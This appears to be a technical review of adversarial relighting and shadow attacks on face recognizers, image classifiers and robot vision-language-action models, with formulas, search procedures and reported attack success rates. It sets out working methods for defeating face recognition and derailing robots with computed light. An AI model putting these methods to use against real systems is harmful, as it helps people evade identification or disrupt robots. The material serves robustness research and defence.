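# Adversarial relighting and shadow attacks, and whether training against them helps with natural changes of light

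## How light forms an image and how an attacker can vary it

Adversarial relighting means making a computer vision model fail by changing only the light on a scene. The usual target is an image classifier, a neural network that takes a photograph and outputs a label such as "stop sign" or a person's name. The attacker might move a lamp, direct a patch of sunlight onto a road sign, or hold up a piece of card to cast a shadow on the sign. In a digital attack, a program computes how an existing photograph would look under the new light. In a physical attack, someone sets up a real lamp or card and takes a new photograph.

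Light also changes without an attacker. Evening comes, or a robot goes to work in a different kitchen, and a model that did well on its test images starts making mistakes. Both kinds of failure may happen because the model depends too heavily on the lighting in its training images. If so, training it on the lighting that does the most damage might protect it against both attacks and natural changes. But this is uncertain, and the training may stop the attack without reducing the mistakes that natural changes cause.

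Most of the relevant experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and used networks that are small by 2026 standards, but newer systems have the same weakness. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, shone a simulated spotlight on a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm completed 81.2% of its attempts at one set of tasks in normal light, 15.4% under spotlights with random settings, and none under the spotlight that a search had picked for maximum harm. Training on images with randomly altered colour, brightness, contrast and sharpness raised the success rate above 77% under both kinds of spotlight. But a model trained this way also learned to ignore colour. On a real arm in ordinary light, it succeeded only 48.8% of the time at a task that required telling a red ball from a blue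 one, against 78.8% for a model without this training.

The problem goes beyond robots. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) reports that optimized lighting significantly degrades advanced vision-language models, which describe pictures and answer questions about them. Changes in lighting can also cause failures without an attacker. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) reports that systems often fail to recognize the same objects in a new place or at another time of day, and judges that training on artificially altered images still leaves them short of human vision. Moses et al., in *Face Recognition* (1994), had already found that changing the lighting or viewing direction almost always altered the image of a face more than changing the person did.

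### A matte surface under one lamp

A pixel records the light that reaches the camera from one small patch of the scene. The simplest useful account of that light is the Lambertian model. It treats every surface as perfectly matte, so that a patch scatters light equally in all directions and looks equally bright from wherever the camera stands. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, use it in this form:

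$$\text{image} = \text{reflectance} \times \text{shading}(\text{normal}, \text{light})$$

Reflectance is the share of incoming light that a surface sends back, close to 0 for soot and close to 1 for fresh snow. The normal is the direction pointing straight out of the surface. Shading is the part of brightness that depends on how the surface is turned toward the light. For one distant lamp of strength 1, shading equals the cosine of the angle between the normal and the direction of the lamp, because the same beam covers a larger area on a tilted surface. If the lamp is behind the surface, shading is zero.

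If a patch has reflectance 0.6 and a lamp is 60 degrees from its normal, the pixel value is 0.6 × cos 60° = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Moving the lamp to 20 degrees from the normal raises the cosine to about 0.94 and the pixel value to about 0.56. The move multiplies the pixel value by 0.94 / 0.50, or about 1.88.

The reflectance has dropped out of that last figure. This is very convenient for relighting, which means producing an image of the same scene under different light, because nobody has to work out what the surface is made of:

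$$\text{new image} = \text{old image} \times \frac{\text{shading}(\text{normal}, \text{new light})}{\text{shading}(\text{normal}, \text{old light})}$$

Zhang and Guo's team relight photographs of faces this way. Their program still has to estimate the normals and the old light from the photograph. The ratio doesn't help where the old shading was close to zero, because the pixel values it multiplies are also close to zero.

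A second patch, on the other side of the same face, might start at 20 degrees from the lamp and end at 60. Its brightness would fall from 0.56 to 0.30 while the first patch's rises, a combination that no brightness slider can produce.

The model simplifies how light behaves. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018), which attacks classifiers with rendered scenes, states the assumptions: surfaces are matte, light travels from source to surface to camera without further bounces, and the sources are far away. A shiny car bonnet breaks the first assumption, light reflected from a red wall onto a nearby object breaks the second, and a desk lamp breaks the third. The 0.30 and 0.56 above are amounts of light, but image files usually store these on a compressed scale, where they become about 0.58 and 0.78.

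### Light from every direction

A direction and a strength are enough to describe one distant lamp. In a real room, light arrives from the windows, the ceiling and every pale wall, so a full description must give a brightness for each direction on a sphere around the object. Spherical harmonics are a set of smooth functions on that sphere whose weighted sum describes such a pattern, much as a sum of sine waves describes a sound. The first function is constant and represents equal light from every direction. Each of the next three is brighter on one side, along the left-right, up-down or front-back axis. Five more vary about twice as fast. The weights on these nine functions are called the lighting coefficients.

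For a matte surface whose normal has components $(x, y, z)$, the shading under these nine works out as a short polynomial:

$$c_0 + c_1x + c_2y + c_3z + c_4xy + c_5yz + c_6xz + c_7(x^2-y^2) + c_8(3z^2-1)$$

Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan, in *An Efficient Representation for Irradiance Environment Maps* (2001), showed that nine coefficients reproduce the light falling on matte objects with an average error of about 1% if the sources are distant. Nine are enough because each patch collects light, weighted by the cosine, from the whole half of the sphere it faces, and this averaging removes fine detail. Relative to the constant function, a matte surface keeps two thirds of the strength of the next three functions, a quarter of the following five, none of the next seven, and about 4% of the nine after those. Two rooms with very different arrangements of small lamps can therefore shade a plaster bust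 almost identically.

An attacker can search nine numbers far more easily than the pixels of an image. Smooth light also tends to look natural, so the search rarely produces an absurd image. Liu and Tao's group make this point about natural-looking light for their own attack, which uses 49 coefficients for each of the three colour channels.

The polynomial cannot reproduce sharp shadows, for two reasons. First, it depends only on the normal, so two points on a flat wall get the same shading even if a tree blocks the sun from one of them. Calculating what blocks the light would fix that, but not the second problem, which is that a crisp edge needs a small, intense source and a handful of smooth functions can only describe broad ones. Ng, Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan (2003), in *All-Frequency Shadows Using Non-linear Wavelet Lighting Approximation*, noted that methods using low-frequency light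 gave only very soft shadows, and instead used wavelets, which can represent abrupt changes.

### Shading, cast shadow, exposure and colour

The term "bad lighting" covers changes that affect pixels in different ways. A change of shading multiplies each pixel by a factor that depends on which way the surface faces, as in the worked example. A cast shadow is a darker region where an object blocks the light. It also multiplies each pixel by a factor, but this factor depends on the object's position and can change abruptly across a thin edge.

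A traffic sign is flat, so it has one normal, and moving a distant lamp brightens or darkens the entire face by the same amount. To put a pattern on it, an attacker needs a shadow or a patch of extra light. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of real shadows in 400 photographs, using a colour scale that separates lightness from two colour values. On average, lightness in shadow was 43% of its value outside, while the two colour values were 99% and 90% of theirs. Their attack on signs therefore darkens a triangle without changing its colour.

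Exposure is the amount of light the camera lets in. Changing it multiplies every pixel by the same factor, until the brightest ones reach pure white and lose their detail. Changing the colour of the light multiplies red, green and blue by different factors, which is why white paper looks orange under an old-fashioned bulb. Cameras correct for both automatically, within limits. Watanabe and his co-authors left these corrections on in their physical tests, and the spotlight still cut the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 0% on a task that did not depend on colour.

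*LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a set of robustness tests for robot models, separately varies light colour, light direction, cast shadows and the strength of highlights on shiny surfaces, which the Lambertian model ignores. Separate tests are useful because training can cover one kind of change and miss the others. For example, randomly brightening and darkening images, a standard step in training image models, varies exposure but adds no shadow edges.

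### Large in pixels, obvious to the eye

Much of the research on fooling classifiers has used faint noise. The attacker may change every pixel, but only by a tiny amount, often 8/255, or about 3% of the pixel's range. This limit is a stand-in for human judgement, on the assumption that nobody will dispute what the picture shows after such small changes.

A change of light can easily exceed this limit. In the worked example, moving the lamp by only 40 degrees raises the pixel's value in the stored file by about 0.19, six times the limit. Liu and co-authors compared pixel noise with changes to lighting and object shape, with the largest pixel change in each case about 0.82, most of the available range. The noise produced unrealistic images, while the scene changes produced more realistic ones because the pixels changed together in a way that a physical scene allows. Relighting does not alter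 an object's reflectance or shape, which people use to recognize it, so a stop sign half in shade still looks like a red octagon with the word STOP on it.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) conclude in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* that training against faint noise cannot give similar protection against changes in light or weather, because those changes fall far outside the small region around each image that such training covers.

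A physically possible lighting change can still be an unfair test. With too little light there is nothing to recognize, and under a strong red lamp a person may not be able to tell a red ball from a pink one. It is hard to call a classifier's mistake in such cases a flaw. Lighting attacks therefore need limits too, and someone has to choose them by looking at the images. The robot study chose the ranges for its training images this way, so that none came out completely white or completely black.

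### Worst-case, random and natural light

The formal name for such limits is a perturbation set. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, define it informally as the set of examples that count as equivalent to a given image $x$. They write it $\mathcal{S}(x)$. An attack then looks for the member of the set on which the model does worst:

$$\underset{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)}{\text{maximize}} \; \ell(h(x'), y)$$

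Here $h$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label, and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. For faint noise, $\mathcal{S}(x)$ contains every image within a small distance of $x$, and for light it contains every image that relighting can produce with lighting parameters within stated limits. These parameters are the few numbers that describe the light, such as its direction and strength, or the corners and darkness of a shadow. An attacker adding noise to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can adjust 150,528 values, while an attacker changing smooth light on a face can adjust nine.

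Worst-case lighting is the setting of those parameters, within the limits, that most increases the model's error. In practice, the term means the worst setting a search has found, and a better search may find a worse one. Random lighting is a setting drawn by chance from the same limits, without looking at the model's errors. Every attack needs it as a control, as the robot experiment shows. Random spotlights alone lowered the arm's performance by 66 percentage points, and 300 rounds of searching lowered it by another 15. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the robot failed more because it generalized poorly than because it had a weakness only a clever attacker could exploit.

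A natural illumination shift is a difference in light between training and use that no attacker chose. It is easily confused with random lighting, which does real harm in this field. Drawing nine lighting coefficients at random does not produce a realistic sample of room lighting, because light in real rooms comes mostly from above and from a few windows. Lighting in real rooms can also fall outside the limits that a researcher picked.

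Wong and Kolter treat a perturbation set as a reasonable stand-in for real changes only if, for each real pair of original and altered images, it contains something close to the altered one. For random sampling, the real changes should also be likely draws from the set. A set of smooth relightings fails the first condition for the shadow of a lamp post. A model might perform perfectly under every light in that set without having been trained on the shadow.

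### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's architecture and its training data. This is rarely realistic, but researchers assume it to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and read outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the trained parameters.

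How an attacker searches for bad light depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate how the loss changes with each pixel and multiply this by how that pixel changes with each lighting coefficient. Summing these products over all pixels gives the direction in which to adjust each of the nine coefficients, and a few small steps can make the loss much higher. For smooth light, it is easy to calculate how a pixel changes with a coefficient. In the polynomial above, raising $c_1$ by a small amount changes a pixel by that amount times its reflectance times $x$.

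A black-box attacker has to try different settings and observe the results. Zhong's group used only the classifier's confidence scores as they moved their triangle, and the robot attack relied on how far the arm strayed from its normal path. An attacker can also design the attack on their own model and hope that it works on the target too, which researchers call transfer across models.

An attacker's physical control over the light is separate from their knowledge. In the robot study, the attacker could set the lamp's colour, strength, height and beam width, but could not move it sideways or adjust it after the robot started work. Someone shading a road sign has to account for the sun's movement.

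The standard defence is adversarial training, in which a program keeps searching for the altered images on which the current model does worst and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. NIST counts it among the most promising defences but warns that it tends to lower accuracy. For large models, the search can take too much computation. Watanabe and colleagues defined a worst-case objective for their improved training method, but drew the image changes at random instead of searching for the worst ones.

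## Attacks that relight a face

A face recognition system uses a neural network to turn each photograph into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers. The network is trained to give photographs of the same person embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. The system then compares a new photograph with a stored one using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It reports a match if the similarity is above some threshold, so someone who wants to avoid recognition has to lower the similarity below it.

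Zhang and colleagues, whose relighting formula appears in the previous section, lower it by changing only the light. They posted the attack in 2021 and published a journal version in 2024. They tested the attack on three well-known recognizers, FaceNet (2015), CosFace (2018) and ArcFace (2019), so the results apply to networks that are now seven to eleven years old.

### Ten steps through nine coefficients

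The program gets the normals by fitting a three-dimensional face model to the photograph, and estimates the nine coefficients of the light already in the scene. It then looks for new coefficients that solve

$$\hat{L} = \underset{L'}{\arg\min} \; \text{sim}\left(\phi\left(\frac{f(N,L')}{f(N,L)}\, I\right),\; \phi(I)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |L'_i - L_i| \le \epsilon$$

Here $I$ is the photograph, $N$ the normals, $L$ the old light, $f$ the shading and $\phi$ the recognizer. The fraction is the ratio of new to old shading, so the first embedding is of the relit face and the second is of the original. ε limits how much any one coefficient can change.

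The search takes ten steps. Each step moves every coefficient by ε/10 (0.04 when ε = 0.4) in whichever direction lowers the similarity, however weak the effect. A coefficient that moves the same way all ten times ends ε away from its starting value, which is the most it can change.

Followed exactly, this procedure cannot take its first step, because the search begins at the original photograph, where similarity to the original is highest and the slope is therefore zero. In practice, a tiny random change or even a rounding error is enough to start it, because any nonzero slope produces a full step.

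On the scale of the polynomial in the previous section, an evenly lit face might have a shading of 0.5 everywhere. Raising the left-right coefficient by ε = 0.4 changes the shading of a cheek whose normal has $x = 0.8$ from 0.5 to 0.82. The opposite cheek, with $x = -0.8$, drops to 0.18, so one side of the face is about 4.6 times as bright as the other. With ε = 0.8, the darker cheek would reach −0.14, which the objective allows even though no lamp can produce negative light.

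The objective also rewards any move away from the original face. This helps a person go unrecognized, but it does not make them look like a particular other person. Because the search can change the constant coefficient along with the others, it can darken or brighten the whole face as well as change where the light comes from.

### Predicting the harmful light in one step

An attacker using the first method has to repeat the ten steps for every photograph and needs access to the recognizer's gradients to do so. The second method does this work in advance. It chains three networks. The first estimates the light in the photograph, the middle one converts that estimate into adversarial light, and the last redraws the face under the new light. Zhang's team trained the first and last networks as an ordinary relighting system and froze them. They then trained the middle one against FaceNet to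 minimize the similarity between the relit and original embeddings plus the average change per pixel. The trained system needs one pass per photograph and no access to FaceNet.

On FaceNet, the faster one-step network does less damage than the ten-step search at ε = 0.4, but more than the search at ε = 0.2. The network also has no setting like ε to limit the change in lighting. Its pixel term discourages large changes but doesn't cap them, so the attacker can't state in advance how far the light will move.

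More subtly, a network that redraws the face can alter a mole or a wrinkle. The shading ratio leaves such details in place because it multiplies existing pixels by a smooth factor.

*Geometry-Driven Shadow Harmonisation for Composited Faces* (2026) points out that relighting methods which regenerate skin pixels do not limit how much a face's identity or texture can change. Some of the lost similarity could therefore come from slight changes to the face itself rather than from the new lighting.

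### Results on three recognizers

Zhang's team used 16 photographs of each person from two public collections, CelebA and VGGFace2. They kept eight as references, relit the other eight, and compared every relit photograph with every reference. This is a fairer test than the objective because each relit photograph is compared with other pictures of the person rather than with its own original.

The team reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve shows how many true matches a system accepts for each rate of false matches, as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a random pair of photographs of one person scores higher than a random pair of two different people, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. BRISQUE and NIQE are automatic image-quality scores, and higher is worse. The figures are for CelebA, with every attack designed on FaceNet:

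| Photographs | FaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace | BRISQUE | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.9965 | 0.9459 | 0.9613 | 33.48 | 4.23 |
| Ten steps, ε = 0.1 | 0.9946 | 0.9374 | 0.9527 | 33.24 | 4.17 |
| Ten steps, ε = 0.2 | 0.9841 | 0.9168 | 0.9317 | 34.38 | 4.27 |
| Ten steps, ε = 0.4 | 0.8952 | 0.8394 | 0.8486 | 39.87 | 4.83 |
| Ten steps, ε = 0.8 | 0.7245 | 0.7300 | 0.7328 | 44.68 | 5.70 |
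| One-step network | 0.9631 | 0.8549 | 0.8694 | 36.66 | 4.32 |

FaceNet put a pair in the wrong order about 0.35% of the time before the attack, 10.5% at ε = 0.4 and 27.6% at ε = 0.8. Random relighting within ε = 0.4 left the AUC at 0.9928, so the adversarial search caused nearly all the damage at that limit. The AUC for VGGFace2 also fell, from 0.9736 to 0.8339 and then 0.6789 at the same two limits.

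These figures don't measure how many people a working system would fail to recognize. AUC averages over all thresholds, while an operator picks one, often a strict one that allows very few false matches. An attack could do much more harm at that threshold than it does on average.

The search did not use ArcFace or CosFace, yet at ε = 0.4 their AUC falls by 0.107 and 0.113, slightly more than FaceNet's 0.101. At ε = 0.2 they lose more than twice as much as FaceNet. FaceNet started closer to a perfect score, so the losses are hard to compare exactly, but the search clearly found light that is difficult for all three networks.

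The one-step network's results are stranger. It lowers the score of FaceNet, the model that guided its training, by only 0.033, but lowers the scores of ArcFace and CosFace by about 0.09 each. Unintended changes from redrawing the face might explain this, if ArcFace and CosFace are more sensitive to small changes. However, the team describes using a relighting network of the same design for its random baseline, and the smallest random changes lowered ArcFace's score only from 0.9459 to 0.9444. Running the photographs through the attack network with their original light would show whether redrawing is the cause.

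### Light from below

For each attacked photograph, Zhang's team drew the shading of a plain sphere under the old and new light and marked the point where the shading differed most. When ε is 0.1 or 0.2, the marks cluster at four places around the centre. At 0.4 and 0.8 they spread out, and the team concludes that FaceNet is more sensitive to light from below.

The search method may partly explain the four clusters. Ten signed steps tend to change all nine coefficients by similar amounts, and the combined effect tends to be strongest along the diagonals of the sphere. That can't explain why the bottom stands out from the top, since the functions treat the two alike. But the team recorded only the size of the difference, not its sign, so a mark at the bottom could mean that the attack added light there or removed it.

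Adding light from below might work well because most photographs show faces lit from above, which leaves the underside of the chin and nose dim. The relighting formula divides by the old shading, so the same added light brightens dim areas by a larger factor. Adding 0.3 to the shading makes a chin at 0.2 appear 2.5 times as bright, but a forehead at 0.8 only about 1.4 times as bright.

People also have trouble with faces lit from below. Light from above normally leaves the eye regions and mouth darker than the rest of the face, and light from below reverses the pattern. In *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences*, viewers became aware of upright faces sooner than upside-down ones, but this advantage was smaller when the light came from below. *Faces in shadows* cites earlier findings that light from below can impede recognition or even stop people seeing a face as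 a face. A recognizer may therefore fail on a portrait lit from below because the picture is harder to recognize.

### Errors in the relit photographs

An attack that searches for ways to fool the recognizer can also exploit errors in the relighting. Suppose the side of a nose has a normal with $x = 0.7$, but the fitted face model puts it at 0.4. In the even light of the earlier example, raising the left-right coefficient by 0.4 should make that patch 1.56 times as bright, but the program makes it only 1.32 times as bright. The relit nose then has the shading of a flatter nose. If that shading confuses the recognizer, the search will favour it, even though no real lamp would produce it.

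The formula also can't draw cast shadows, such as the one a nose casts across the cheek under a strong side lamp, or remove a shadow already in the photograph. The one-step network doesn't solve this, because it reuses the design of deep portrait relighting (DPR), a 2019 network. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards High Fidelity Face Relighting with Realistic Shadows* that DPR was trained mostly on diffuse light and handles only soft shadows. *Learning Physics-guided Face Relighting under Directional Light* (2019) likewise found that DPR handles only smooth lighting.

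Hou's team also measured the errors against real photographs, using a studio collection with 19 lighting conditions per session. They relit one photograph to match another from the same session and compared the two. DPR's mean squared error was 0.0702, or a typical error of about a quarter of the pixel range. Much of this was error in overall brightness, but the typical error was still about 17% after the best possible correction for that. Their own method, which predicts a ratio image and gives extra weight to shadow edges in training, had a typical error of about 17% before the correction and about 15% after it. These results show how far a convincing relit portrait can be from a real photograph, although they measure DPR itself and not the shading-ratio attack.

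It is harder to judge whether faces relit with a large ε still look natural. The quality scores worsen steadily above ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.4 the relit CelebA faces still score better than the unaltered VGGFace2 photographs, at 39.87 against 41.70 on BRISQUE and 4.83 against 5.01 on NIQE. The loss of quality at ε = 0.4 is therefore within the range of ordinary photographs. At ε = 0.8 it probably isn't, because the relit faces score worse on both measures. Both scores respond to image distortions, so a sharp, clean portrait with impossible light could still do well on them. Zhang's team did not ask people to rate the faces.

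### One volunteer under a real lamp

A physical test avoids the relighting errors because the camera records the effect of real light. Zhang's team computed adversarial lighting for one volunteer, reproduced it as closely as they could with a bulb on a robotic arm, and took a new photograph. The volunteer's similarity to a reference picture was 0.7099 in the original light. It fell to 0.3107 in the digitally relit image but only to 0.5896 under the real lamp, a drop about 30% as large as the digital one.

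The lamp probably explains much of the gap, because a single bulb can only add light from one place, while nine coefficients can describe a pattern with several bright and dark regions, including less light from some directions. The camera may matter too. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) report in *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to hide a person's identity, that physical attacks designed without a model of the camera are much less successful when captured by a real one, because the lens, sensor noise, white balance and compression alter them. Their example is printed patches, which easily lose fine detail. Compression should affect smooth light less, though automatic exposure could undo part of a change in brightness.

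The test used only one volunteer, which is very little evidence, but it shows that a computed light can be partly rebuilt in a room and that it lowers the score there. We can't tell whether FaceNet would have failed to recognize the volunteer, because the team gives no threshold for a match, and a score of 0.5896 might count as a match in one system but not in another.

Real light can seriously disrupt face recognition even when no attacker has optimized it. *EventFace* (2026), a study of face recognition with cameras that record changes in brightness, includes an ordinary colour photograph under strong side light whose similarity to its indoor reference was only 0.1635. This is one chosen example, and the score isn't directly comparable with the volunteer's because it comes from a different recognition setup.

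### Relighting attacks since 2024

The closest recent successor uses relighting to protect people's photographs from face swapping. Face-swapping programs put one person's face on another's body, and many use a face recognition network to extract the identity they copy. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) alter a person's photograph so that the network extracts the wrong identity. They search the same nine coefficients, usually together with faint pixel noise, and try to fool eight ArcFace networks at once. The face-swapping programs they target use other recognition networks.

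Lyu's team also addressed two weaknesses of the earlier objective. They held constant the two coefficients they associate with overall brightness, so the search can't succeed by making the picture too dark. They also penalized any other coefficient that fell outside the range usually seen in a set of training images.

Relighting alone worked fairly well. An attack counted as successful if the swapped face's closest match among 1,000 photographs was no longer the right person. Relighting succeeded in 50% to 54% of cases against four of the five programs, which failed on less than 2% of unaltered photographs. The fifth program already failed on 45% of unaltered photographs, and relighting raised that to 73%. On the first four programs, relighting alone succeeded more often than faint noise alone. Relighting and noise together succeeded in 70% to 97% of cases.

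This is evidence that harmful light transfers to networks the attacker has never seen, but it is indirect because the swapping program processes the relit photograph before it is scored. A more direct test compared original and altered photographs on three other recognizers, CosFace, SphereFace and ElasticFace. Similarity fell by about 0.98 on each, so the recognizers rated the two versions as almost unrelated. The altered photographs included the pixel noise, so the drop can't be credited to the light.

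Keeping the light ordinary weakened the attack. When Lyu's team multiplied the weight of the penalty by ten, the success of the combined attack on one program, SimSwap, fell from 69.9% to 42.6%. The team also asked 72 people to rate the images. For the combined attack with the normal penalty, 34.5% of ratings reported strong artifacts, compared with 7.4% for the original photographs and more than 60% for two rival attacks. Nobody rated relighting on its own, so it is unclear how much the light and the noise each contributed to the artifacts.

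*ProjAttacker* (Liu et al., 2025) projects computed patterns onto a face and models both the reflection from skin and the processing inside the camera. *Omni-Angle Assault* (Yuan et al., 2025) uses ultraviolet sources placed around the head. Both can produce local patterns that no smooth change of room light would create. *Lighting is Unreliable* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) relights video. It shares an author, Qing Guo, with the original face attack. The changes to the video are subtle enough to pass unnoticed, but they mislead 11 methods that estimate heart rate from tiny variations in the light reflected by the skin.

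## Attacks that change the light in a rendered scene

The face attacks had to estimate the shape of a head and the light already on it, and mistakes in either estimate could end up in the relit photograph. Rendering computes an image from a three-dimensional model of an object, its surface colours, a camera position and a description of the light. The attacker knows all of these exactly, so attacks on rendered scenes avoid these estimation errors.

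Rendering requires someone to build the scene first. Several recent attacks avoid this work by using a generative model to redraw an ordinary photograph under new light. This works on almost any photograph, but the model may also change parts of the image other than the light.

### From the classifier's error back to the lamps

A differentiable renderer produces an image and also calculates how much each pixel would change if any lighting coefficient changed slightly. Liu and colleagues built one in 2018 and connected it to an image classifier. With $U$ for the lighting coefficients, $I$ for the image and $C$ for a cost that the attacker wants to lower, their attack repeats one step:

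$$U \leftarrow U - \gamma \, \frac{\partial C}{\partial U}, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial U} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial U}$$

Backpropagation through the classifier gives $\partial C/\partial I$, the renderer provides $\partial I/\partial U$, and γ sets the step size. The cost $C$ is the negative of the classifier's loss on the correct label, so lowering it pushes the classifier away from that label. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer adds the loss on that answer's label to the cost.

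If surfaces are matte, lamps are distant and light doesn't bounce between surfaces, the effect of a lighting coefficient on a pixel depends only on the surface's reflectance and normal there, which keeps the rendering calculation simple.

Suppose an object has three visible patches, facing left, forward and right, with $x = -0.8$, $0$ and $0.8$ and a reflectance of 0.5. The attacker wants to lower a loss that changes by 2, 1 and −3 per unit of extra brightness in each patch. An attacker who could edit pixels would darken the first two patches and brighten the third. The left-right lighting coefficient has a gradient of 0.5 × (2 × −0.8 + 1 × 0 − 3 × 0.8) = −2, so with γ = 0.05 it rises by 0.1. This makes the right patch 0.04 brighter and the left patch 0.04 darker. The coefficient for even light has a gradient of 0.5 × (2 + 1 − 3) = 0, so it doesn't change. The front patch keeps the same brightness,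 because these two coefficients can't darken it without also changing its neighbours.

Of Liu's 49 coefficients per colour channel (147 in all), 18 have no effect on a matte surface, and another 22 have at most about 4% of the strength of the constant function. A gradient step moves each coefficient in proportion to its effect, so the attack works mainly through the same nine smooth functions as the face attack. Its advantage over the face attack is that it can weight these functions separately for each colour, for example by adding blue light on one side and orange on the other.

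Like the face attack, the renderer leaves out cast shadows. This is a serious omission, but it makes gradients easier to compute, because a pixel jumps from light to dark when the edge of a shadow crosses it, and a jump has no useful gradient.

### Results on ImageNet classifiers

Liu's team attacked ResNet-101, a 2015 network with 101 layers that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They gathered 75 detailed, textured models of objects from commercial websites and rendered them from 16 directions against plain colours and real photographs. They kept only the renderings that ResNet-101 labelled correctly before the attack. Any later error can therefore be attributed to the attack, but this selection also makes the network's high confidence on these images weak evidence that the renderings look real.

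In one example, the network identified a T-shirt with 86% confidence in normal light. Under the adversarial light, its top answer was "miniskirt", but with only 28% confidence, and "T-shirt" was second at 21%. Optimized light fooled the network more often than random light did when each lighting coefficient was kept within a fixed limit.

The team then tested four other networks on 5,000 adversarial images designed to fool ResNet. The images with adversarial lighting fooled AlexNet (2012) 81.2% of the time, SqueezeNet (2016) 78.6%, VGG (2014) 65.0% and DenseNet (2017) 43.5%. These rates are high for networks not used in the search. But AlexNet is much weaker than ResNet-101, and the team had selected renderings that ResNet classified correctly, so AlexNet probably got some of them wrong in the original light too. The DenseNet figure is more convincing because DenseNet is about as accurate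 as ResNet on ordinary photographs.

An attack that uses a real lamp has to work from more than one camera position. Liu's team took 500 views of an object that the network classified correctly, optimized the light on a few of them and tested it on the rest. To optimize for several views at once, the method adds up their gradients before each step. Light optimized on one view fooled the network on 29.4% of unseen views, and light optimized on five views fooled it on 64.2%. Small changes to the object's shape, found in the same way, fooled it on only 0.6% with one view and 3.6% with five. One likely reason is that a detailed shape has more than 10,000 adjustable points, which the search can tune to a single view, while a few smooth patterns of light affect every view.

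### Daylight with three controls

The 147 coefficients can describe many kinds of light that would never occur outdoors. Liu's team therefore also tried the Preetham model, a standard formula for the light of the sky. Its three parameters are the sun's height, the sun's compass direction and the haziness of the air. These determine all 147 coefficients, so the attack needs one more factor in the chain rule, the derivative of each coefficient with respect to each parameter.

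The team still found harmful daylight, but with more difficulty. The full attack can strengthen blue light from the left without changing anything else. In the daylight model, moving the sun changes the whole sky's brightness and colour together, and many of those changes may help the classifier while others hurt it. The search can follow only the part of the gradient that moving the sun or changing the haze can produce. It also can't put the sun underneath the object, because the sun's height is limited to between the horizon and directly overhead.

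This restriction makes each successful attack more informative, because a driver could encounter that light. It also reduces the need for gradients. Twenty values for each of the three parameters give 8,000 combinations, few enough to render them all and measure how common the harmful settings are. A grid over 147 coefficients would be far too large to render.

### Lamps in simulated rooms

Newer attacks on rendered scenes mostly target robots and use ready-made simulators. Watanabe and colleagues searched for their spotlight in a physics simulator without gradients, choosing each new setting of its six parameters from the results so far. A search took 4 to 14 hours on one graphics processor, compared with a few seconds for Liu's gradient method, but it produced a single spotlight for a whole set of tasks. The attack cut the success rate of OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters,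 from 84.0% to 1.6% on one set and from 54.8% to 10.4% on another.

Unlike Liu's renderer, this simulator draws shadows and reflections. Watanabe's team left them off in training but turned them on for every test. The robots did well with them in normal light, so shadows alone don't explain the failures. But a strong spotlight casts shadows unlike anything in the training images, which may explain some of the failures. To move the attack into a real room, the team limited the simulated lamp to red, green or blue, tried several of the resulting attacks on the physical arm and kept the most harmful. The simulator therefore only had to produce good candidates, which is easier than predicting the exact image. A second robot model, π0.5, fell from 77.5% to 25.0% on the task that didn't depend on colour.

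Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, varied only the overall brightness of a simulated house to attack two navigation models, SPOC and FLaRe, which follow written instructions such as finding a particular object. Their search tries a slightly brighter and a slightly darker setting, keeps whichever leads the agent further from its goal, and occasionally steps the other way to avoid getting stuck. In object-finding tasks, the search caused failure in 60.4% of the episodes that SPOC completed in normal light and 47.3% of those that FLaRe completed. Random brightness caused failure in 23.2% and 12.2%, respectively.

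The comparison exaggerates the gap between random and optimized light, because the search continues until a setting makes the agent fail, while the random control gets one try per episode. If each random try had an independent 23.2% chance of causing a failure, four tries would cause at least one failure in about 65% of episodes. Failures at different brightness levels are surely related, so 65% is too high, but a fair control would have used as many tries as the search.

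Li and colleagues also let the attacker switch the light on and off during an episode, which raised SPOC's failure rate to 96.2%. The same number of switches at random moments raised it to 85.9%, so most of the harm came from the switching itself. Choosing when to switch added only about 10 percentage points.

### Relighting a photograph without a scene

An attacker who has only a photograph can relight it with IC-Light, a diffusion model from 2024. A diffusion model is a network that produces an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. In IC-Light, this process is guided by the original photograph and a picture or description of the desired light. IC-Light needs no mesh, normals or reflectance because it learned how light usually looks from its training images.

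*When Lighting Deceives*, by a team at Beihang University, describes the best-documented attack of this type. The attacker places three soft glows on the image, each with a horizontal and vertical position, an intensity and a radius. The brightness at a point $z$ is

$$F(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} I_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-(x_i,y_i)\rVert^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

and IC-Light redraws the photograph to match. The 12 numbers describe spots on a flat picture and not lamps in a room, since nothing says how far a light is from the camera. IC-Light has to guess the rest.

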